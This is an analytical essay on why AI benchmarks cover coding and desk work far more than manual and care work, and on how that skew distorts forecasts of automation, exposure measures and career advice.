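Language models can also hold conversations, so they could be tested on how well they calm an angry customer or comfort a bereaved relative by text. Such tests are rare too, which suggests that the gap exists partly because these skills are hard to grade.

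### Some results are much easier to check

Wang and colleagues blame the gap on "methodological convenience". In their view, developers favour work with clear written instructions and easily verified results. They inferred this from the pattern of coverage and did not test it, but the rules of other benchmarks support their explanation. For example, the Remote Labor Index includes only projects that graders can judge by looking or listening.

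Code is unusually cheap to check. SWE-bench can reuse tests written by the programmers who fixed the original problems. Comparing two documents takes an expert over an hour in GDPval, and a robot trial requires equipment and someone to reset the scene. The table shows how checking costs could differ for 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's public set. It uses one hour per document comparison, a lower bound from GDPval. The other figures are invented: staff cost $60 an hour, and each robot task needs 20 attempts of 20 minutes.

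| Method | Staff time per task | Staff time for 220 tasks | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Almost none once the check exists | Almost none | Close to zero |
| Expert comparison | 1 hour | 220 hours | $13,200 |
| Robot trial | 6.7 hours | 1,467 hours | $88,000 |

A single robot attempt would take less staff time than an expert comparison, so most of the difference comes from repeating the attempts. Repetition is hard to avoid because a robot may pick up a cup once and drop it the next time. Even if a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. The robot, the room and any damage would cost extra.

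Some manual work is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a repaired tap still drips or a shelf is level. The main expense for these tasks is staging the work, so high grading costs don't explain why benchmarks leave them out.

Care is harder to grade because its effects are often delayed and have several causes. *Let's Call Home Care Work What It Is*, an article by PHI, a US organisation that advocates for care workers, cites the economist Nancy Folbre's point that many benefits of care build up over time and reach people other than the client. An aide who keeps a client mobile may prevent a fall months later and allow a daughter to keep her job. Neither result would appear in a test that ends with the visit, and both depend on doctors, relatives and luck as well.

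### Selection rules favour large wage bills and digital tasks

Some of the gap comes from developers' written rules. GDPval includes only occupations in which most of the work is digital. This rule excluded home care aides, even though the occupation's total wages would probably have qualified it.

Total wages matter more within desk work. In Mercor's statistical model, coverage rises with the logarithm of an occupation's total wages.

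This result doesn't show whether developers are attracted by high pay or by large numbers of workers, because

log(wage bill) = log(number of workers) + log(average pay).

A model that includes only the wage bill gives headcount and average pay equal weight. A million workers earning $40,000 count the same as 400,000 earning $100,000, since both groups earn $40 billion in total. Entering headcount and pay separately would show which matters more and would be an easy addition to Mercor's analysis.

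Benchmarks barely cover the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks but cover many similar tasks done by lawyers. This is the best evidence that money affects what benchmarks cover. All three occupations work mostly on screen and produce documents that someone could check, so neither modality nor grading explains the difference very well. Mercor's preference for economically valuable benchmarks may exaggerate the difference, though.

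Selection rules are also less fundamental than the other causes. A developer who requires digital tasks probably does so because language models work on computers, and one who ranks occupations by wages probably has customers or investors in mind.

### Developers test what they know and sell

Many benchmarks come from companies with an interest in the work they test. Harvey sells software to lawyers and released a legal benchmark, and the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode. Harvey's benchmark has 1,749 tasks, compared with roughly 58 legal labels in the collection that Wang and colleagues studied. Legal documents were digital long before 2026, so legal tasks may have been scarce for lack of a company with a reason to test them. Home care has no obvious equivalent, because a chatbot can't help someone out of bed and would be useful to a care agency mainly for paperwork.

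Developers rarely say directly why they chose a test, but Anthropic did for one involving a robot. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four, one with access to Claude and one without, and asked both to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Anthropic said it didn't expect robotic fetch to have much economic value. The first reason it gave for the test was that it built on earlier research, which included evaluating how well Claude could contribute to AI research and development, so even this physical test came partly from an interest in AI research.

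Commercial interest can't fully explain the gap either. GDPval comes from OpenAI, which sells AI models, yet it covers at least as many job families as any other benchmark in the audit by Wang and colleagues. SWE-bench, which covers only three, began as a university project. The developers' own experience may matter as much as their employers' products, since computer scientists in both universities and companies know programming well and have probably never worked as care aides. A study could separate the two influences by comparing academic and company benchmarks while holding the type of task constant.

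### People already use AI mainly for computing and writing

Developers may also be responding to demand. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that computing and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of US employment. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of employment. Transport, food service and construction also make up a smaller share of sessions than of employment.

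Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's survey, so the low figure for management does not mean that they avoid AI, though the survey wasn't a representative sample of workers. Anthropic attributes the low figure to managers using Claude for tasks other than managing. Management therefore falls below its share of employment when tasks are counted, but would be well above it if users were counted instead.

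*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 requests made to Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an assistant built into its office software, during one week in February 2026. Almost 60% were for information or improvements to existing content. Editing text accounted for nearly a quarter of all use, while programming, analysis and writing new content together made up only about 20%. If benchmark developers copied office use, they would test more editing and less programming.

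*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), which was built from public data, also found more varied use. It matched 668,380 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks. Use was concentrated in the arts, business, finance, programming, mathematics and science, with the arts ahead of computing. Legal work had the lowest use of any white-collar field. The conversations came from people given free access to ChatGPT, many of them using models that are now several years old, so their use may differ from that of today's paying customers.

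A measure from Microsoft researchers allows a sharper test of whether benchmarks follow use. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from 2024 to calculate how applicable AI was to each occupation. For each activity that made up at least 0.05% of use, the team multiplied its importance to the occupation by the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task and the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If half of an occupation's work met the threshold and the two shares were 80% and 50%, the score would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

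| Occupational group | AI applicability score |
|---|---|
| Retail sales workers | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.24 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Construction trades workers | 0.07 |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

The low scores for construction and home care fit the benchmark gap, but the highest scores do not. Retail sales workers score about the same as computer workers, yet Mercor found benchmarks covering only six of 22 sales occupations, compared with 29 of 36 in computing. Secretaries score higher than lawyers, even though benchmarks favour lawyers. Scores also correlated only weakly with wages (0.13, where 1 is a perfect match), so following usage alone would not lead developers to the best-paid work.

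The test isn't conclusive, because an activity that makes up 0.05% of use counts as much as one that makes up 5%. Retail could score highly even if few people in retail use AI. The data are also from 2024, before agents became common.

Benchmarks may also influence how people use AI. SWE-bench came out in 2023, but according to Anthropic, most Claude use was still ordinary conversation as late as mid-2025, and long agentic sessions have grown quickly since. Coding benchmarks gave AI developers a target, better coding models attracted programmers, and the resulting use may have justified more coding benchmarks. To find out whether benchmarks or use came first in other fields, researchers would need several years of usage data and the benchmarks' release dates.

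In at least one case, AI use clearly helped determine what was tested. Somerstep and colleagues created nearly 5,000 test scenarios for nine occupations, which they chose partly because they appeared often in the team's index of AI use and partly because they had enough suitable software for an AI agent to operate. A language model wrote the scenarios and another round of automatic judging scored them, so even tests that cost very little to make can leave out the same occupations.

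### Care has low status and poor data

Feminist economists argue that markets and statistics undervalue care. Women have long done much of it unpaid at home, so employers can treat it as a natural ability rather than a skill that deserves higher pay. Care is also undervalued because, as Folbre argues, its benefits are shared. If an aide's work helps the client's relatives, those relatives' employers and the health system, the client's fee won't reflect its full value.

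Good evidence for the claim about pay comes from *Wages of Virtue* (2002), in which Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre followed American workers over time. They found that care jobs paid both men and women less than other jobs, even after allowing for education, experience and many features of the job. The study can't rule out every other explanation. For example, some people may accept lower pay for work they find meaningful.

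"Unskilled" is also a poor description of what aides do. PHI lists skills such as understanding dementia, spotting a worsening wound, moving a client safely and staying calm with someone in pain. It notes that carpentry is considered a skilled trade even though it doesn't require a college education, while care work usually isn't considered skilled. According to PHI, 87% of US home care workers are women, 62% are people of colour and 31% are immigrants, and the low status of these groups has helped to keep pay and recognition low. The work also takes place in private homes, where few outsiders see it.

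Low status could affect benchmarks through pay and data. Developers often choose occupations by wages, and O*NET still lacks ratings for some basic care tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues note that it leaves out volunteering and work in the home altogether. Usage statistics organised by occupation also miss this unpaid work. Anthropic found that personal conversations make up about 35% of use on weekdays and almost half at weekends, when people ask for more emotional support and medical advice. Some of these requests probably come from people looking after relatives, but the statistics don't assign them to any occupation.

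None of this shows that low status makes researchers avoid testing care. If status were the main cause, benchmarks would include plenty of physical work from prestigious occupations, such as surgery or dentistry. The medical benchmarks described earlier test conversations and documents instead. One of the two physical benchmarks in the collection that Wang and colleagues studied consists of everyday activities, which have little prestige. Status probably matters more for digital work, where benchmarks cover the work of lawyers more than that of legal secretaries.

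### Moravec's paradox and the difficulty of physical work

Calling work unskilled often means that most people could learn it quickly, but that is a poor guide to whether a machine could. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

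Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so efficient that people hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so it feels difficult even when the computation is fairly simple.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, which take up 34% of working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to today's robots, but robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair even in tightly controlled environments. Many of these robots would have trouble crossing a cluttered room, which a toddler can do.

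General-purpose models have also become much better at controlling robots. In Anthropic's robot-dog test in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed every task the human teams had managed, about 20 times faster than the faster team. They stress that robotics is still far from solved. The human teams also weren't robotics experts, and much of their difficulty was in connecting to the robot and programming it, which is closer to software work than to the coordination of a one-year-old.

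*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) further supports the paradox by comparing how five Claude models handled six everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use. Still, the same model could reason about the situation in words and fail to recognise it through the robot's camera.

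Moravec's paradox therefore still holds for reliable work in cluttered, unpredictable places, though much less for factories, warehouses and roads. It explains why capable robots arrived later than capable chatbots, but it explains the shortage of tests less well. Researchers looking for the limits of AI want tasks that systems fail at, and manual work includes many of them. A test can't rank systems if they all score zero, but that is no longer the case for most physical tasks.

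The cost of robots may discourage testing more than difficulty does. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks and that, if prices keep falling as they have, this share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A company that sells language models has little commercial reason to measure work that its customers would still pay people to do. Faster progress in robotics could shorten the 40 years considerably.

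### Ranking the causes

Ordered by the strength of the evidence that they shape benchmarks, the causes are:

1. **Selection rules.** Developers have published them, and their effects on particular occupations are easy to trace. They mostly put other causes into practice.
2. **Modality.** Developers explicitly cite physical work as a reason to exclude occupations. This is the best explanation for missing manual work and hands-on care, but it can't account for the neglect of management.
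3. **Grading and staging costs.** The Remote Labor Index's rule is direct evidence, and the pattern across desk work fits. Nobody has yet measured how much coverage changes when checking gets cheaper.
4. **The developers' knowledge and interests.** The examples are clear but few, and they don't separate what a company sells from what its staff know.
5. **Existing use.** Computing ranks high in both use and testing, but retail and secretarial work don't fit, and better tests may themselves have increased use.
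6. **Low status.** The evidence that society underpays care is strong. The evidence that this directly affects the choice of benchmark tasks is mostly circumstantial.

The ranking would probably be different for desk work alone. Modality matters little there, and the contrast between lawyers and their secretaries makes pay and status more plausible explanations. Offering the same funding and grading help to teams building benchmarks for legal secretaries, plumbers and home care aides would be a good test of the ranking. If the secretarial benchmark appeared quickly and the other two did not, a lack of money and attention would explain much of the gap in desk work, and the difficulty of physical testing would remain the main obstacle in manual and care work.

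## Correcting a forecast of automation

A forecast of automation usually uses evidence about what AI can do to estimate the share of jobs or working hours it could automate. Benchmarks cover only a small part of the working day, so a forecaster who relies on them has to make an assumption about the rest, and that assumption can affect the forecast more than the benchmark scores do.

### Working out the possible range

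Suppose tests cover a share c of all working hours, and a system succeeds at work that takes up a share s of those hours. The share of all work it can do is then between cs, if it would fail at everything untested, and cs + (1 − c), if it would succeed at everything untested.

In Mercor's map of the US economy, c is about 0.10. If s is 0.80, the system can do between 8% and 98% of all work. A forecaster who reports 80% assumes the system would do just as well in the untested 90% of hours.

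The gap between the two limits is 1 − c, the share of working hours not tested, so better scores don't shrink it. Raising the score s from 80% to 100% would lift both limits by two percentage points and leave them 90 points apart. Testing another tenth of working hours would bring them ten points closer, even if the system failed every new test.

Other evidence can narrow the range without new tests. Physical work takes up 46% of US working hours, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on Anthropic's robot study. A language model without a robot can't do any of this work. If all the tested hours are non-physical, the maximum share of working hours it could do falls from 98% to 52%.

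Benchmark developers often choose hard tasks, and Mercor left out tests that the best systems have nearly solved, so untested desk work may be easier for AI than the tested kind. Much of a legal secretary's work, for example, may be easier than the lawyers' tasks in a benchmark. The upper limit should therefore not be lowered to 43%, the figure that would follow from assuming that untested desk work is at least as hard.

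A random sample is safer. Suppose evaluators draw 400 tasks from the untested non-physical work, choosing tasks in proportion to the time they take, and the system completes half of them. The margin of error is about five percentage points for that work. Because it makes up 44% of all hours, this adds about two points of error to the overall estimate.

| Evidence | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
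| Tests of a tenth of working hours, with 80% success | 8% | 98% |
| The same, with physical work ruled out | 8% | 52% |
| The same, plus 400 random tasks with 50% success | 28% | 32% |

In this invented case, a forecaster would learn far more from 400 well-chosen tasks than from thousands of extra programming tasks. Drawing the sample would be difficult in practice because it requires good estimates of how long each task takes and a fair way to score each one.

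### Turning a passed test into hours saved

Even a precise estimate of what a system can do isn't enough to estimate the time it saves, because people have to check its work and redo its failures. Suppose a report takes an hour to write, a system produces an acceptable one 80% of the time, and each attempt takes 15 minutes to check. If a worker rewrites the failures from scratch, the average report takes 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, which saves 55% of the time rather than 80%. If checking took 50 minutes, the average would be 62 minutes, which is longer than writing the report without the system, even though its success rate is the same.

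Checking AI output can become a large part of the job. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so employees built tools to monitor the agents instead. Employees got more done, including more code per person and more sales per representative, but six hours of agent time clearly didn't replace six hours of human work.

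Anthropic roughly halved an earlier forecast of productivity growth after analysing Claude's error rates on complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*.

Automation also depends on employers and workers adopting the system. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, distinguishes predicting which tasks AI can do from predicting which tasks people use it for. The difference can be large even in computing, where there are many tests. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* estimates that language models could in theory help with 94% of computing tasks, while observed use of Claude covers 33%.

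Usage figures can overstate adoption too. Anthropic reports that in 49% of the jobs in its sample, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in its first report. A task can count towards that figure even if only some of the workers who do it use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes current adoption as widespread but shallow, because in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it.

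### How benchmark skew enters exposure measures

Many economists use exposure measures, which link AI progress to occupations through the abilities the work requires. This lets them assess jobs that no benchmark covers. For example, progress in image recognition could affect security guards even if nobody has tested AI on their work.

Felten, Raj and Seamans developed one of the best-known versions. According to *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026), the 2021 measure starts from a list of AI applications compiled by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. People judged how closely each application relates to the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral expression and manual dexterity. An occupation's score then depends on how important each ability is to the work and at what level the work requires it. If the list is mostly about language,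 images and games, few applications relate closely to the abilities that matter in manual work, so manual occupations get low scores regardless of what robots can do.

Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, tried to cover AI research more fully. They compared 119 occupations by linking 59 general work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 benchmarks. The benchmarks go well beyond language and include RoboCup, a football competition for robots.

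A care worker's score shows how this method treats physical tasks. One of the 59 tasks is lifting or moving people. Its weight comes from a European survey that asks workers how much of their time they spend on it. Tolan and colleagues convert the seven possible answers, from "never" to "all of the time", to a scale from 0 to 1. They then use a set of criteria to decide which cognitive abilities the task requires. For lifting, an obvious candidate is sensorimotor interaction, or coordinating perception with movement. Finally, they factor in how much AI research there is on each ability.

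This simplified example uses invented numbers. Lifting people has a weight of 0.5 in care work, and 4% of AI research concerns sensorimotor interaction, so lifting adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to the care worker's score. Reading letters has the same weight in a clerk's job, but 16% of research concerns language comprehension, so reading adds 0.08 to the clerk's score. Reading adds four times as much as lifting because researchers work more on language. The calculation doesn't include how well any AI system does either task.

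If a company built a reliable lifting robot without publishing a benchmark, the care worker's score would stay the same. If researchers released dozens of new lifting benchmarks and every robot failed them, the score would probably rise. Tolan and colleagues had a good reason to use research activity, since results on different benchmarks are hard to compare and often improve in jumps. Their method gives a reasonable picture of where AI researchers are directing their effort, but a poor one of what AI can do in occupations they neglect. Because all 14 abilities are cognitive, it also leaves out the strength needed to lift someone.

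Newer measures use benchmark scores directly, but they still depend on which benchmarks are chosen. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) connects progress in areas such as language, reasoning and vision to O*NET's 52 abilities. Language and vision tests provide no evidence about some of these abilities, such as stamina and trunk strength.

*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) matches 383 benchmarks, in categories such as mathematics, coding and vision, to human abilities, skills and knowledge by comparing the wording of their descriptions. This gives every ability some similarity to every benchmark, so a physical ability can get a score from tests that only sound related. Such a score is harder to spot than a zero and may be no more informative.

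In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published four levels of relative exposure, from low to very high, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Nordqvist reports in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026) that the accompanying data compare five outside measures, two of which use records of people's interactions with AI. Those two will reflect who uses chatbots today. Nordqvist takes low exposure to mean that an occupation is less affected than others, not immune, because software can take over a plumber's paperwork long before a robot can fix the pipes.

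A simple correction would be to publish the number of relevant benchmarks beside each exposure score. An ability with no benchmarks should be marked "unknown", because a score of zero looks like evidence that AI can't do the work.

### Comparing two measures of robot exposure

Sartor and colleagues apply the same kind of method to robots. They compiled 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, from 78 documents. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each O*NET ability, from 0 to 4, and the team added up the ratings for each ability after converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. An occupation's raw score is the average of these totals, weighted by

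(importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7).

The team did this for 774 occupations. Pile-driver operators have the highest exposure, heavy truck drivers are in the top ten, and university language teachers come last. Exposure tends to be higher in low-paid work. The lowest-paid twentieth of occupations average 0.23 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest-paid twentieth average 0.65 below it. For language models, the pattern is the reverse. The table compares the two kinds of exposure, with 0 as the average occupation:

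| Job family | Robot exposure | Language model exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

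The three groups that include most paid care score close to average for robots, partly because the formula averages abilities. Manual dexterity has a total of 7.00 across the robot capabilities and oral expression has 1.54, so a job that relies equally on both would score 4.27. But a robot that could handle a patient's arm and couldn't explain what it was doing might not be able to give anyone a bath. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their index treats capabilities separately and can't represent tasks that require several at once.

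Home care aides also seem to be missing from this comparison. It includes only 2.1 million healthcare support workers, though that group should contain 4.3 million aides. Computing has the same problem, with only 0.2 million workers. The older language model index uses outdated occupation codes, so only 682 of the 774 occupations matched. The broad contrast between manual and desk work probably still holds, but the healthcare support figure is weak evidence about home care.

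The other limit is deliberate. Sartor and colleagues told the language model to assume that a robot already had each capability and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. Their index therefore ranks occupations by how relevant robots could become. It can't show whether any robot can do the work now.

In Anthropic's robot study, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff instead assess whether robots that developers have already demonstrated can do each physical task. They separate tasks robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, from those they can do in fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, or in unpredictable ones, such as public roads. Driving ranks high in both studies. Repair work is among the most exposed families for Sartor and colleagues but scores low for Legate-Yang and Massenkoff. This difference makes sense because repair requires hand skills that robot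 developers are still trying to build.

A demonstration is still weaker evidence than regular use. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a system that seems to have solved a task in a demonstration may easily fail at it in deployment. A robot may also do the main task but not the work around it. In 최's account of the Anthropic study, robots can weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

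Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that about 80% of working time is exposed to robots or language models. A forecaster could use that figure as a rough upper limit, but not as a success rate, because it includes robots that work in a few prepared sites and language models that may need a person to correct them.

### Extrapolating from software

Some forecasts rely on trends instead of a single score. The best-known trend comes from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. METR's original study used 170 research and software engineering tasks and found that the horizon was growing rapidly.

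METR later looked at other fields and found that the horizon varied widely. It was much shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for programming, and it grew more slowly for self-driving. A forecast that applies the software trend to office work or driving could therefore be wrong about both the starting point and the speed of improvement.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much broader set of work. They took more than 3,000 O*NET tasks that involve text, gave examples to over 40 language models, and collected more than 17,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. Raters scored each response from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. The team counted a score of 7 or more as a success, meaning that the response was at least minimally sufficient without edits.

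Models succeeded about 60% of the time, and task length made surprisingly little difference. Making a task ten times longer lowered a 60% success rate only to about 52%. In METR's software tasks, by contrast, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer.

The slope determines what a longer horizon means for workers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the horizon in their data doubles every 3.8 months. But because a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.31, one doubling raises a 50% success rate to only about 52%. If the same increase in length lowered the log-odds by 2, one doubling would raise 50% to about 65%. With that steeper slope, workers could see AI go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a year, whereas with the flatter slope the change would be gradual but spread across far more tasks.

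Part of the difference may come from the methods. The workers who rated the responses also estimated how long the tasks take, and errors in those estimates would make the slope look flatter than it is. They also judged whether a manager would accept the work, which may miss mistakes that appear only when somebody uses it. But the slope stayed about the same when Mertens and colleagues adjusted for differences between occupations and models. Success clearly fell with task length in about a quarter of job families, and the rest showed no clear relationship. These results are good evidence against applying the slope from software to all other work.

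Success rates can also mislead when a test leaves out physical work. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 73%, and legal work had the lowest, at 47%. Because the study excluded purely physical tasks, the 73% applies to the written tasks in repair work and doesn't show that AI is better at repairing boilers than at drafting contracts.

Sartor and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each success rate by the share of the family's tasks that language models could plausibly help with. They use slightly different success rates from the same project, ranging from 49.8% to 69.0%. After the correction, the share of all tasks that models complete acceptably ranges from 12% in construction to 52% in computing, mostly because the share of tasks suitable for testing varies fivefold between families. These figures are still too low for today's systems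 because they pool results from models released between 2023 and 2025.

If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect models to succeed at 80% to 95% of text-related tasks by 2029, with success defined as minimally sufficient quality. They regard this as a fast scenario because progress could slow. The forecast is more credible than one based on software tasks alone because it draws on tasks from every job family, but it still covers only work that involves text.

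### When untested tasks limit growth

Adding up automated hours can also give a wrong estimate of economic growth, because many tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without the other. In home care, for example, producing more visit notes does nothing for a client who still needs a bath.

Suppose an aide spends six hours a day on visits, and each visit takes 45 minutes of hands-on care and 15 minutes of paperwork.

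| Change | Minutes per visit | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 6 |
| AI does all the paperwork | 45 | 8 |
| Equipment cuts hands-on care to 30 minutes | 45 | 8 |
| Both | 30 | 12 |

Once AI does all the paperwork, better scores on paperwork tests no longer affect the number of visits. Any further growth in visits depends entirely on hands-on care, which the tests leave out. Together, the two changes add six visits, while either alone adds two.

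The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. If it needs all tasks in fixed proportions and the workers freed by AI can move to the remaining tasks, automating a share a of the work can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − a). Output could grow by up to about 9% if AI automates 8% of the work, the lower limit of the first calculation, and up to fiftyfold if it automates 98%, the upper limit. The gap between these two results comes from the 90% of hours that are untested.

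In real economies, a video call can replace some home visits, which weakens the bottleneck, but an accountant who loses work to AI may be unable or unwilling to become a care aide, which strengthens it. Bottlenecks can also move. At Anthropic, employees' attention became the limit, and Lee notes that firms may redesign roles and teams around the new constraint.

Skewed benchmarks can skew forecasts of automation. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* treats jobs as bundles of tasks. It lets readers enter how capable they expect AI to be and how widely they expect people to use it, then projects the 2030 economy from those inputs. A reader who enters a success rate from a software benchmark as if it applied to every task will get a misleading forecast, even if the model is sound.

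The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that AI could remove the bottleneck. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI system capable of all remote work could probably operate robots too, and could work out which machines to build to replace human labour. It predicts that producing those machines at scale would then take only a few years. If that is right, physical work would delay rapid growth but not prevent it.

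The argument assumes AI that can do remote work in general, but current systems still fail at many ordinary office tasks. It also depends on whether reasoning skill carries over to controlling machines, which researchers can test now.

### Errors in both directions

A forecast that applies benchmark scores to the whole economy will usually overstate what AI can do today. So far, AI has affected jobs much less than the highest exposure figures would suggest. The Decoder cites a study of 25,000 workers in Denmark that found no measurable change in wages or hours despite heavy use of AI. It also cites a Stanford study of US payroll records that found a 13% fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, while employment among their experienced colleagues held steady. The studies cover different countries and groups, so they don't contradict each other, and neither supports a forecast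 that treats exposure as job loss.

The opposite error is to treat physical work as safe because AI benchmarks contain so little of it. General-purpose models are getting better at supervising robots. In tests by Anthropic, earlier models destroyed most of the value of a specialised robot control system when they supervised it. The best current models recover most of that value and can help with tasks that the control system can't do alone. Supervision still makes the system somewhat worse at tasks it can already do, and Anthropic found that recent Claude models struggled to move a ball precisely with a robot dog. But the improvement is large, and someone who follows only coding and office benchmarks would miss it.

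Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that physical work robots can't do takes up about 12% of all working hours and has shrunk by about 2% a year. If that trend continues, its share of working hours would fall by only about two percentage points in ten years.

But that trend could stay flat during a major change. If a robot that can now fold laundry only on a prepared table learned to do it in any bedroom, the list of tasks robots can do would not grow. A fall in price would not lengthen the list either. According to 최, robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, and a further 20% cut, which would take about seven years at that pace, would make robots cheaper than people for only about 0.8% of working hours. A forecaster who wants early warning of faster automation in manual work should therefore track where robots work reliably and what they cost, as well as how many tasks they can do.

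## Judging whether employers, care services and governments are prepared

Readiness for AI has two meanings. A system is ready for a workplace if it is reliable enough when the staff there use it. Workers and institutions are ready if they can cope when AI changes or removes jobs, or when a system they depend on fails. For example, a care agency might buy excellent scheduling software but have nobody left who can plan visits when it breaks down.

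### Testing for readiness

A benchmark usually tests a system under tidy conditions. To find out whether the system is fit for use, an employer also needs to try it in the workplace with ordinary staff and compare the results with those from the old way of working. In home care, those results would include falls, missed doses and time spent with clients.

How reliable the system must be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an automatic visit note saves an agency $5 and an uncaught error costs $500. The tool pays for itself only if fewer than one note in 100 contains such an error. If an overnight fall alarm also saves $5 a night but a missed fall costs $50,000, the limit is one missed fall in 10,000 nights.

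It takes many trials to show that a system meets such a limit. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. The agency would need 300 flawless notes, or 30,000 flawless nights. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, so a system with a perfect score for one occupation could still fail 10% of such tasks.

No benchmark can show whether people and institutions would cope, because that depends on things like savings, training places and spare staff. But a care agency could test its own preparedness by switching off its scheduling software for a day and checking whether every client still gets a visit. An employment office could follow laid-off clerks for two years and record how long they were out of work and what their next jobs paid.

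### The advice to choose manual or care work

Several prominent people recommend manual trades as protection from AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects jobs such as plumbing to survive for a long time because they require adaptability and physical skill, according to The Irish Times' *Is a plumbing career the answer to surviving AI?* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has also spoken of a need for hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, but he was describing demand from factory construction, which could fall even if robots never learn to do these jobs.

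Parents seem to agree with the advice. In a US poll by Jobber, a company that sells software to tradespeople, more than half named plumbing, carpentry and electrical work as the careers that feel safest from automation, while only 18% named software development.

Some people are already acting on the belief that hands-on work is safer from AI than office work. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes workers leaving offices for teaching, health care and the trades, and Digital Journal's *'Job forever'* (2026) reports a surge of interest in US trade schools. Fortune dates the rise in trade school enrolment to the years since the pandemic, so AI may explain only part of it. A government that moves training money from office skills to trades is relying on the same belief.

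The evidence for the advice varies in quality. Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* (2025) cites Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot conversations, which lists the 40 occupations least vulnerable to language models, nearly all of them manual. The list shows that chatbots are of little use to roofers, but it doesn't measure whether robots could do their work.

Employment data are more persuasive. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that the Stanford payroll study found falling employment among young workers in highly exposed occupations but not in less exposed ones. Nordqvist reports that forecasters expect the US to need more electricians, cooks and home care aides in the years up to 2035. Robots are also still too expensive for most physical work. The advice is therefore reasonable for the next several years, at least for repair and hands-on care. It is weaker for driving and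 warehouse work, which robots can already do in some places. It is also less certain over a whole career, because the forecasts end in 2035 and a plumber who starts training at 20 will need work long after that.

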